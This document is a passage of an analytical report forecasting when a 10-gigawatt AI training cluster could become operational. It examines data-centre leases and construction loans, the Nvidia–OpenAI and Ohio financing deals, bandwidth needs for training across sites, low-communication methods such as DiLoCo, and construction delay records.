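| Lease | The tenant, if the landlord fails to deliver on the agreed terms | From the delivery of each building | OpenAI's lease in Ohio |
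| Closed construction loan | The lender, if the borrower breaks the terms | The lender pays before or during construction | $15.2 billion for five sites that Anthropic will use |
| Money spent | Nobody | Already paid | Abilene and Colossus 2 |

An investment commitment can fix the amount of money without fixing the date. A lease may bind a tenant for 20 years, but the rent starts when the builder finishes. In its August quarterly report to regulators, Nvidia (2026) said it had signed $25 billion of leases for its own data centres. The leases had not yet begun, and their expected start dates ranged from 2026 to January 2033. Nvidia warned that many of the dates were "subject to and dependent on timing of facility construction completion".

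A closed construction loan is better evidence of a date. Lenders usually want to see a site, a power supply, permits and a tenant before they lend. Interest also builds up before the building earns anything, so the developer loses money every month it is late. But the loan covers only the buildings named in it, so a loan for the first building of a planned 10 GW campus is strong evidence about that building and weak evidence about much later ones.

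Chip orders commit a buyer to a product but not to a site, because the buyer can send the same chips elsewhere. They still show roughly how far ahead the industry has committed itself. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026, though some of these orders can still be cancelled. About $267 billion of the total falls due by January 2029, and only $12 billion after that. Nvidia has therefore prepared for heavy demand through 2028 but has committed to very little for 2030–2032, when SB Energy plans to fill much of the Ohio campus.

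Large investment announcements also differ in how firm they are. In August 2026, Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with several investment firms for platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, but it told investors that the memorandums "may not lead to definitive agreements". This figure is separate from Stargate's $500 billion and from the estimated cost of the Ohio campus, and adding the three together would be a mistake.

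### The Nvidia–OpenAI letter of intent

The pledge in Nvidia and OpenAI's September 2025 letter includes both 10 gigawatts and $100 billion, but it does not predict a 10 GW cluster. OpenAI announced that Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" progressively, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. Outlook Business' *Nvidia-OpenAI $100Bn Partnership* reports that the plan was to invest $10 billion at the start and the rest gigawatt by gigawatt.

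Nvidia's investment, averaging $10 billion per gigawatt, would have covered between a fifth and a third of the cost. OpenAI and its partners would have had to fund the rest, and most of Nvidia's money would have arrived only as the systems were installed. Nvidia would also have got back more than it invested, because OpenAI would have spent around $30 billion per gigawatt on hardware, most of it Nvidia's.

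The companies gave a date only for the first gigawatt. If OpenAI had deployed it in late 2026 and then added one gigawatt a year, the tenth would have arrived in late 2035, or in early 2031 at two a year. Both schedules, and any slower one, were consistent with the letter.

The letter also didn't name a site, so ten 1 GW campuses would have fulfilled it. Wildeford's withdrawn forecast, however, had assumed a single cluster.

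The two companies expected to settle the details within weeks but had not done so by December. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the deal was still unsigned. By then, Nvidia had told investors that there was "no assurance that any investment will be completed on expected terms, if at all". Two months later, Huang told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would "invest one step at a time", according to Fortune (2026).

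A smaller deal followed on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $30 billion from Nvidia as part of a $110 billion funding round. Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the Financial Times, had reported that this investment would replace Nvidia's earlier $100 billion plan. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang more or less confirmed this in March, saying that a $100 billion investment was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026)).

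| | Letter of intent, September 2025 | Announcement, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment | Up to $100 billion | $30 billion |
| Nvidia capacity | At least 10 GW | 5 GW |
| Use | Training and running models | 3 GW for running models, 2 GW for training |
| Completion date | None | None |
| Named sites | None | None |

The February deal allots only 2 GW to training, which matters more for a training cluster than the smaller total does. Even if OpenAI put all 2 GW on one campus, the cluster would have a fifth of the 10 GW originally announced. OpenAI has since agreed to use more Nvidia systems, mainly in Ohio, but under a different contract.

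Even the letter's one date now looks tight. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin systems, which Nvidia began shipping in volume only in its August–October quarter. Nvidia sold about $20 billion of these systems that quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At Foxconn's price per rack, that is about 2,200 racks, enough for roughly 0.6 GW. By this rough estimate, all the Rubin systems Nvidia had sold to all customers by late October would not have filled OpenAI's first gigawatt.

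### Stargate, Broadcom and AMD

When OpenAI, SoftBank and their partners announced Stargate in January 2025, they said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. They later added a target of 10 GW, which works out at $50 billion per gigawatt, the same as Huang's upper figure.

Stargate's pledge runs to January 2029, four years after its announcement, but that is a target for investing the money, not for running chips. In September 2025, OpenAI said it expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of that year. "Secure" meant finding sites and partners, so OpenAI could meet that target before the data centres were operating.

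The partners also have no single $500 billion fund to draw on. Different developers build the sites, and each has to arrange its own financing, so one site can go ahead while another waits for a lender.

Nearly half of Stargate's four years have passed, and only the Abilene site is running, with 1.2 GW of facility power. At $30–50 billion per gigawatt, Abilene accounts for $36–60 billion, or 7–12% of the pledge. The share spent so far is higher because the partners have also started work on six other sites. If those open in late 2028 as projected, Stargate will come close to its 10 GW goal roughly on time, spread over seven sites.

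OpenAI signed two more chip deals in October 2025. The first was for 6 GW of processors from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, starting with 1 GW in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million of its shares, in stages that depend partly on how many gigawatts OpenAI buys. This resembles the conditional investment in the Nvidia letter, except that AMD provides its own shares.

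The second deal was a term sheet with Broadcom for 10 GW of chips designed by OpenAI. Broadcom and OpenAI planned to start installing them in late 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. This is the only one of the three chip deals with a date for the last gigawatt. The chips are for OpenAI's own facilities and its partners' data centres, so the 2029 date applies to part of a fleet and is not a forecast for a single 10 GW cluster.

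Together with the original Nvidia letter, these deals came to 26 GW of chips. OpenAI's seven Stargate sites and the Ohio campus would have about 20 GW of facility power combined if the developers finished everything, which would not be enough to run all of those chips.

### The Ohio financing

OpenAI's Ohio deal is firmer because it has a named site, developer and tenant. SB Energy pays for the buildings, and OpenAI "will begin paying only as completed capacity becomes available for lease". If construction is late, SB Energy loses rent and OpenAI pays nothing for the unfinished capacity. OpenAI plans to pay from its revenue and money it raises from investors.

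Under that arrangement, SB Energy's lenders would have to provide money years before the first rent payment, then rely for 20 years on a tenant, OpenAI, that has no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia's credit guarantee addresses the second risk by covering specified losses if OpenAI fails to pay.

Nvidia describes the terms in its August report:

- The guarantees cover leases for about 4.25 GW of IT power, in nine phases that correspond to nine data centres.
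- Nvidia's total obligation is capped at $105 billion. It covers only defined parts of the rent and power payments.
- Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that building starts. SB Energy must first meet the conditions for the building to be ready for service.
- The amount at risk falls over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays. The guarantees also end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.
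- Nvidia can choose to support about 3.8 GW more, but has no duty to.

If OpenAI stopped paying, SB Energy would first try to find another tenant or sell. According to a separate Nvidia filing quoted in Universal Asset Owners (2026), Nvidia would pay roughly the difference between a guaranteed minimum value of the lease and what SB Energy recovered. OpenAI would then owe Nvidia that money, but if it could not pay its rent, it might not be able to repay Nvidia either.

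The guarantee's cap works out to about $25 billion per gigawatt of IT power, while SB Energy plans to spend about $20 billion per gigawatt of buildings. The guarantee is therefore large enough to reassure a lender that someone will pay for a finished building. It gives much less reassurance that SB Energy will finish the building, because it takes effect only once the building is finished. Construction lenders must accept the risk of late permits, missing gas plants and rising costs.

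Nvidia expects the first of the nine data centres to enter service in its fiscal year 2029, which runs from the end of January 2028 to the end of January 2029. This is consistent with SB Energy's plan for first power in 2028. Nvidia gives no date for the ninth, and the option on the rest of the campus is also undated.

The guarantee also shrank during the negotiations. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion. The Wall Street Journal then reported a figure below $120 billion, three days before the companies announced $105 billion. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* adds that Nvidia made the cut to address investors' concerns about its exposure, and that the new terms initially covered only half of the project. Nvidia has therefore backed only about half of the campus that OpenAI has leased.

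Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, months after OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in the company, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026). The two investments total less than 2% of what SB Energy plans to spend on data centres, so they help it develop its projects but can't pay for the campus.

The Ohio campus has reached the lease stage on the scale in the table above. If SB Energy closed a construction loan for even one part of the campus, that would be much better evidence of when the campus will become operational. Closing loans for several parts at once would be better still.

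### Whether money will be the limit

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from one company's experience that money will not soon hold back AI computing. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Investors had agreed to provide much of it before Anthropic's revenue began to rise sharply.

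About $34.5 billion of the debt is for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they always have roughly enough equipment as security for what they have lent. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

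The other $15.2 billion is for buildings at five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and provide the capacity to Anthropic. Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. In both cases the supplier supports the financing with its credit rather than its cash.

The interest rates suggest how much Broadcom's support is worth. Investors charged 5.75% on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom supports, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't support. Part of that gap exists because the supported lenders are also repaid first. If someone borrowed the full $309 billion cost of a 10 GW cluster, a rate 2.75 percentage points higher would add about $8.5 billion a year in interest. That extra cost probably wouldn't stop a project whose owner expected large profits from it.

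The case study is good evidence that a fast-growing AI company can finance a gigawatt or two, but weaker evidence that it can finance 10 GW on one campus. The whole programme costs $50 billion, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for a 10 GW cluster. The largest of the five sites has 430 MW of IT power and $5.7 billion of debt. Lenders to these sites also spread their risk over several developers and regions, which they could not do with a single campus.

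Much of the opposing evidence concerns the suppliers. Nvidia's customers include cloud companies and AI developers that, in its own words, "currently lack" the ability to secure "investment-grade financing capacity" for the infrastructure they need. Nvidia told investors that this could delay projects or make them smaller. It has responded by putting more of its own money and credit behind its customers:

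- It spent more than $70 billion on shares and other stakes in partners and customers in the fiscal year to January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026).
- In the next six months it spent another $42 billion on shares, more than half of the $74 billion its operations brought in.
- It has promised to rent $36 billion of computing from cloud companies that buy its chips, although they can sell that capacity to someone else instead.

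Shilov reports that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026. Critics call the deals with customers circular because part of the money Nvidia provides comes back as chip sales. The main worry for a forecast is that Nvidia's support could fail when customers need it most. If demand for AI fell, OpenAI might struggle to pay its rent while Nvidia's own sales were also falling.

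The cuts to the OpenAI investment and the Ohio guarantee suggest that Nvidia is already near the limit of what its shareholders will accept. The $105 billion cap equals almost half of Nvidia's net worth on its July balance sheet. At the same rate, guaranteeing all 8 GW would take nearly $200 billion. Nvidia has some room, since it spent $39 billion buying back shares in the same six months and could use that money differently.

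The largest technology companies depend less on guarantees, but their capital spending is getting close to the cash their operations bring in. Beyond that point they have to borrow more, sell shares or slow down. They have also signed about $662 billion of data centre leases that had not yet begun and did not appear on their balance sheets when the credit rating agency Moody's counted them (cited in Fortune, 2026). These leases show that the companies expect demand to grow, but they also reduce how much else the companies can safely commit to.

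A tenant's ability to pay year after year may matter more than anyone's ability to raise the initial sum. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data centre owned by a large US cloud company would cost $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital, chip replacement and electricity. At that rate, 8 GW would cost $68 billion a year. The yearly cost would be $104 billion if the hardware lasted only three years and $56 billion if it lasted seven. A tenant would also have to cover the landlord's profit.

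OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, which was not enough to pay for a full 10 GW cluster. But OpenAI will not have to pay for one for years, and revenue in this industry can grow very quickly. Anthropic's grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%, which suggests it expects its customers to keep finding money through 2027.

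Epoch AI is probably right about the next year or two. Developers of the gigawatt-scale sites due by 2028 have more reason to worry about getting turbines and transformers than about getting loans. But a 10 GW cluster needs most of its money later, around when Nesov expected spending to stop growing. Lenders pay for a campus in stages, so if investors lost confidence in 2029, a campus could have five buildings in full use and no money for the sixth. A shortage of money is therefore more likely to leave a 10 GW campus unfinished than to delay its first power.

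### Turning a pledge into a dated estimate

A forecaster can turn an announced sum into an estimate of capacity on a date by following these steps:

1. **Convert money to power.** If the pledge gives only a sum, divide it by about $39 billion to get gigawatts of IT power. This is Epoch AI's $44 billion adjusted from server power. If the pledge gives gigawatts, check which kind of power they measure and ignore the sum.
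2. **Find the sites.** Divide the power among the named sites and take the largest. Power without a site counts towards a fleet, but not towards a cluster.
3. **Find the tenant.** Keep only the buildings that someone has leased or that the owner will use itself.
4. **Find the construction money.** Keep only the buildings with a closed loan, or with an owner that is already paying for them from its own funds.
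5. **Add the building time.** Count 18 to 36 months from the start of construction, or longer if the power supply will take longer. Give no date to buildings that failed an earlier step.

Anthropic's $50 billion plan passes all of these steps. Dividing it by $39 billion per gigawatt gives about 1.3 GW of IT power, close to the 1.43 GW that Epoch AI later found at the five sites. The largest site, Meridian Arc, has 430 MW. Fluidstack has agreed to rent all five, and investors have lent the money to build them. If construction began in early 2026, when much of the financing was arranged, the sites would be finished between the second half of 2027 and early 2029.

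The estimate is therefore about 1.4 GW of total IT power by early 2029, including 430 MW at the largest site. At a PUE of 1.4, that site would have 0.6 GW of facility power, or 6% of a 10 GW cluster. The September 2025 letter between Nvidia and OpenAI promised up to twice as much money, but the second step can't be applied to it because it named no site.

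## Whether the capacity would serve one training run

The owner of a finished 10 GW campus could train a single model on it, but could also run hundreds of experiments or rent it out. A company that wants a 10 GW training run could link several smaller campuses, perhaps years before any single site is large enough.

### How chips share one run

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the chips calculate how to adjust each of the model's parameters to improve its output. These adjustments are called gradients. The next step starts from the adjusted model.

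Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the main ways to divide this work. Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations between chips, which must swap partial results many times within a step. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips different layers of the model. Data parallelism gives each group a full copy of the model and its own part of the batch, so the groups need to combine their gradients only once per step.

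Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre. That delay is too long for chips that swap results thousands of times a second, so engineers keep those chips in the same rack or building. The delay hardly matters for gradients that cross the network once every few seconds, because even over 1,000 km it is only 5 milliseconds each way. Between distant sites, the amount of data is a harder problem than the delay.

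On a single campus, hardware failures are a bigger worry than distance. If each chip fails about once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million has a failure every 13 seconds, and in ordinary data-parallel training every copy of the model has to take part in every step. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) modelled this for Google in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In their model, a cluster of that size spent only 40% of its time on useful work, even when it could drop broken chips and carry on. Splitting it into 16 groups that did not wait for each other raised the figure to 86%. The failure rate was deliberately harsh, so real clusters may do better. But a 10 GW campus would have roughly 1.6 to 4 million chips, so its owner might well divide them into semi-independent groups even though they are in one place.

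### How much data has to move between sites

In the 2025 exchange over OpenAI's 10 gigawatts, a reader asked Nesov whether companies could get around the limits on single sites by training across several. Nesov replied that ordinary pretraining could work across sites with enough bandwidth, and estimated how much it would take for a large model in 2028. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
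|---|---|
| Training system | 2 GW of Nvidia Rubin chips, in about 9,000 racks |
| Model | 80 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, or 160 trillion at 4 bits |
| Gradients | Same precision as the parameters, so 80 terabytes |
| Batch | One 32,000-token sequence per rack, or about 300 million tokens |
| Share of the chips' peak speed achieved | 30% |
| Computing time per step | 2.7 seconds |

The sites have to exchange 80 terabytes in the time it takes to compute one step:

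80 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 2.7 seconds ≈ 240 terabits per second

One pair of optical fibres can carry 30 to 70 terabits per second, so the link needs four to eight pairs. If the averaged gradients need two to eight times as much precision, the requirement rises to 500–2,000 terabits per second, which could take as many as 70 pairs. Overland cables hold hundreds of pairs, so Nesov thought this feasible in principle, especially at the lower end of that range. An established cloud company building near its older sites would find it easier than a newcomer.

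The calculation allows the exchange to take as long as the computing, so the run would take twice as long if the chips sat idle during the exchange. Engineers can avoid some of this delay by sending gradients while the chips work, or by using larger batches so that exchanges are less frequent. With more than two sites, the traffic would probably increase.

A 10 GW system would not necessarily need five times the bandwidth, because the volume of gradients depends on the size of the model, not on the number of chips. If five times as many racks trained the same model at the same pace, the sites would exchange the same 80 terabytes, but the batch would grow to 1.5 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger batches add little because the extra text barely changes the gradients. Epoch AI puts that point at about 1.1 billion tokens for a run of this kind, so the system would be a little past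 it.

### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

Epoch AI has fully designed a 10 GW training run across linked sites. The design places data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km fibre ring. The sites would hold about 51,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips and train a 72-trillion-parameter model in 100 days.

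Each step would take about five seconds, and Epoch AI wanted the exchange to add no more than 5% to that, or 250 milliseconds. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring, and a link of 6,000 terabits per second between neighbouring sites could send the gradients in the remaining time. This is 25 times Nesov's basic figure, mainly because Epoch AI allows much less time for the exchange, but also because it uses 16-bit gradients instead of 8-bit ones.

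| Item | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Laying the fibre, about 120 pairs | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Total for the network | $410 million |
| Building the data centres, without chips | $90 billion |
| Extra training time | At most 5 days in 100 |

The network would therefore add less than 1% to the construction cost. Even at ten times that price, it would cost much less than waiting several years for one site with 10 GW of power.

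The design is only a calculation, and Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants are unlikely to provide so much capacity. The owner would need permits for the fibre in many states and for 23 construction projects. Linked sites also have more points of failure than a single campus and support fewer training methods.

For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest campuses they can and to link sites only when they have to. It mentions that the developer Crusoe has designed a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming to grow to 10 GW. But for clusters above 10 GW, it expects companies to prefer linked sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

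### Training with less communication

Researchers have also found ways to reduce the traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. It then sends only the overall change in its parameters to a coordinator, which averages the changes from all sites and sends back the result.

Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, divides the model into 24 pieces and synchronises one piece at each step. The coordinator combines whatever has arrived after a short grace period, and slow or broken sites catch up later. If this method worked on Nesov's example, it would cut the traffic from 240 to about 10 terabits per second, which fits easily on one fibre pair.

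*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In the paper's tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, the results roughly matched those of ordinary training.

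The method also helps on campuses that fill up over several years, where old chips slow down new ones. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two types of Google chip, with the slowest groups naturally 18% behind the fastest. The chips never had to stop and wait, and the model did about as well as one trained in lockstep.

Other results are less encouraging. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34.7, clearly worse than the 28.2 reached by the same model trained in one place. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated how much precision the updates need. Sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 tripled the number of updates that a 1,000 km link could carry, with little loss of quality. But that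 result comes from a toy model with 22,000 parameters, and the tests on language models covered only early training or short fine-tuning.

Many of the largest models contain separate "experts", only a few of which process each token. Under DiLoCo, every site normally has to store and synchronise all of them. *FoMoE* (2026) proposes that each site hold only some of the experts and that tokens skip the missing ones, which reduces memory use and traffic.

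All of this evidence comes from models thousands of times smaller than the one in Nesov's example. Google's researchers found that their method improves relative to ordinary training as models grow, but nobody has published a test at the scale of Nesov's model. A company with $300 billion to spend on a cluster doesn't need these methods, because it can afford enough fibre to train in the ordinary way.

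### What companies have disclosed

Microsoft has been the most open about its plans. It has built a dedicated optical network to connect its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. It also laid more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year. Microsoft connected the sites because large training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

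Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft has trained across both sites. Microsoft also says the network lets it move different kinds of work between sites to keep the chips in use, so the network would be worth building even if no single run used all of it.

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, using data parallelism. Epoch AI estimates that the run drew between 20 and 200 MW. Nvidia has tested the same approach on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. These examples show that multi-site training works, but both used far less power than 10 GW.

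Even so, linked sites will probably have 10 GW between them before any single campus does. If they finish on schedule, OpenAI's seven Stargate sites would come close to that total around the end of 2028, four years before PORTS-Pike. OpenAI would then have to connect the sites and move their other work elsewhere. Moving the work looks harder, because the company would have to keep serving its customers from somewhere else during the run.

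### Why reinforcement learning tolerates distance

Pretraining is the hardest kind of training to run across linked sites. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Many chips generate attempts, and fewer calculate the adjustments.

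The generating chips don't need to exchange gradients. They send back text, and a billion tokens take up about 4 gigabytes, or one twenty-thousandth of the 80 terabytes in Nesov's example. They also need to receive the new parameters, but not at every step, since they can keep generating for a while with a slightly outdated model. Sending 80 terabytes every ten minutes would require about 1 terabit per second.

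*TensorHub* (2026) reports an experiment with this arrangement, in which one data centre updated the model and another generated the attempts. Every generating chip waited 7.8 seconds for the new parameters with a standard method. With TensorHub, two chips fetched them over the link between the data centres in 2.5 seconds, and the rest copied them locally.

Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a 10 GW run to go to generating attempts at tasks and synthetic training data. If that share were 60%, only about 4 GW would need the kind of network that pretraining requires, and the other 6 GW could be almost anywhere. As the share grows, a company has less reason to put 10 GW in one place.

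### How developers divide their computing

AI developers use their chips to serve customers, to run experiments and to train the models they release. Company filings and leaks give a rough idea of the proportions.

| Company and period | Research and development (R&D) as a share of all computing | Final training runs as a share of R&D spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Over half | 9.6% |
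| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | – | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | – | 22.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | – |

The last column comes from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest of the R&D money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The OpenAI split is from Epoch AI, and the Anthropic figure is from the company's IPO filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill.

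These figures are shares of a whole year's spending, but a large run might last 100 days, so a final run can use more than 5% of a company's chips while it lasts. A 100-day run that takes 10% of the year's R&D computing occupies about 36% of the R&D chips during that time. If R&D has half the fleet, that is 18% of all the company's chips. Nesov's 2026 forecast assumes a higher share for pretraining, between a quarter and a third.

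The fleet a company needs is 10 GW divided by the share of its fleet it gives to the run. The last column shows when a leading company's fleet would reach that size under Nesov's 2026 projection, after converting his IT power figures to facility power.

| Share of the fleet on one run | Fleet needed | Date on Nesov's projection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 GW | Late 2027 |
| 50%, all of R&D at OpenAI's 2025 split | 20 GW | Late 2028 |
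| 33%, the top of Nesov's range | 30 GW | Second half of 2029 |
| 25%, the bottom of Nesov's range | 40 GW | First half of 2030 |
| 18%, from OpenAI's figures | 55 GW | After 2030 |
| 10%, with several large runs at once | 100 GW | After 2030 |

Fleets are growing quickly enough to make the middle rows plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, understood from a Broadcom conference call that Anthropic would need 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028.

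But chip production limits this growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 and have been growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that they could reach about 80% within five years. Well before then, their growth would have to slow to the pace of chip production, unless that sped up.

### Whether anyone will want a 10 GW run by 2030

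Running 8 GW of IT power for 100 days would cost about $19 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's total spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so one run would cost about as much as six months of computing at that rate. If the run failed or the model disappointed, the company would get little in return for that spending.

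Finding enough text is another problem. Epoch AI's design uses 2,000 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose details Epoch AI knows, on a little over 30 trillion. Nesov's smaller 2 GW example needs 1,200 trillion, and he guessed that 250 trillion of those might be unique. Developers would have to repeat text many times or use models to write more, and both may bring diminishing returns.

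The same chips could also do many smaller jobs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could already complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. A company unsure which ideas work may learn more from a hundred medium-sized runs than from a single giant run.

The best evidence that one training run would use the full capacity is how fast training has grown. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest run it knows of is Grok 4's, from 2025. A 100-day run on 10 GW of late-2028 chips would use about 250 times as much computation. The largest runs would reach that level around the end of 2028 if growth continued at fivefold a year, or in mid-2029 at fourfold. On this trend, developers would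 want a 10 GW run before anyone could supply it. But companies have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether the trend has held.

The expected limit on run length would add to this demand. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that if runs stop getting longer after 2027, developers could use more chips or spread training over more clusters.

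Spending is also rising fast enough to make the cost manageable. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Even at threefold growth, Anthropic would be spending $120 billion a year by late 2027, and the $19 billion cost would be less than a sixth of that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts roughly $800 billion of computing commitments in the company's share filing. He reads Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this will spend heavily on R&D. But AI systems doing research might use the extra chips for huge numbers of experiments instead of one large run, so the plan is only moderate evidence of demand for a 10 GW run.

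It is slightly more likely than not that some developer will want a 10 GW training run by the end of 2030, if the total includes reinforcement learning and linked sites. Demand for 10 GW of pretraining at a single site by then looks less likely.

Under the model question, a campus can count as a 10 GW training cluster without ever hosting a 10 GW training run, as long as its network would allow one. Microsoft says each Fairwater site is a single cluster on one flat network, although it also plans to use the chips for many kinds of work. The owner or sole tenant of a 10 GW campus would have a similar reason to connect all the buildings, because the network is a small part of the cost and would make a very large run possible.

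## Combining the evidence into a dated estimate

The evidence on growth, construction, power, chips and money points to dates from 2029 to the mid-2030s. A single date would hide that uncertainty, so a useful forecast gives the probability that a 10-gigawatt training cluster will have become operational by the end of each year.

A fleet, a campus, a set of linked sites and a single-site training cluster each need a separate forecast. For example, one late building hardly affects a fleet's total, but it can keep a campus below 10 GW.

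### Three starting dates for a campus

The growth trend gives the earliest date. If the October 2026 record doubles every 10 months, the largest site reaches 8 GW of IT power in April 2029.

Next, sites already under construction replace the trend for the period to 2028. The largest, Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW in May 2028, which is 1.82 doublings short of 8 GW. If the capacity of the largest site at any given time doubles every 10 months after that, it will reach 8 GW in November 2029. Doubling every year gives March 2030, and doubling every 20 months, the rate that fits current plans, gives May 2031.

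The third date comes from PORTS-Pike in Ohio, the only 10-gigawatt campus with a contracted schedule. That schedule ends in late 2032, but another developer could reach 10 gigawatts sooner.

### Records of delay and cancellation

The last step is to allow for delay, but only in dates that come from plans. Epoch AI's trend uses estimates of when sites reached each size, so it already includes their delays. The completion dates for Fairwater and Ohio are planned, so they need a correction.

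The best records come from other kinds of construction. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) compared planned and actual construction schedules in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam.

| Type of project | Average schedule overrun | Share that ran late | Projects in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0% | 22% | 39 |
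| Transmission lines | 8% | 12% | 50 |
| Wind power | 22% | 64% | 53 |
| Coal, gas, oil and diesel plants | 36% | 76% | 124 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 42% | 80% | 274 |
| Nuclear plants | 65% | 93% | 191 |

PORTS-Pike depends mainly on gas plants. It had about 76 months to go when OpenAI announced the lease, so a 36% overrun would add 27 months and move completion to spring 2035. Abilene and Fairwater Wisconsin have slipped by a similar share of their remaining time, though two sites are a small sample.

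These figures count time only from the decision to build, so the good record of transmission lines leaves out years of earlier disputes over routes. A few extreme delays also raise the averages. Dams overran their schedules by 42% on average, but the median overrun was 27%, and the median is the better guide for estimating the date by which a project has a 50% chance of being finished.

Data centre buildings should keep to schedule better than power plants. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that projects go best when they are fast and modular, and a campus of 17 near-identical buildings is about as modular as a large project can be. *Optimism Bias*, HM Treasury's guidance for British public projects, recommends adding up to 4% to the construction time of standard buildings and up to 39% for unusual ones. In its example, a 28-month job becomes 39 months. Epoch AI's usual and cautious estimates for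 the Milam site in Texas happen to be the same two figures.

Larger projects may be at greater risk of overruns. Hurley describes a Boston University study of 662 energy projects that finished almost two years late on average. The risk of rising costs was significantly higher for projects above 1,561 MW. Ohio's gas plants would total 9.2 GW, although the first is only slightly over that threshold.

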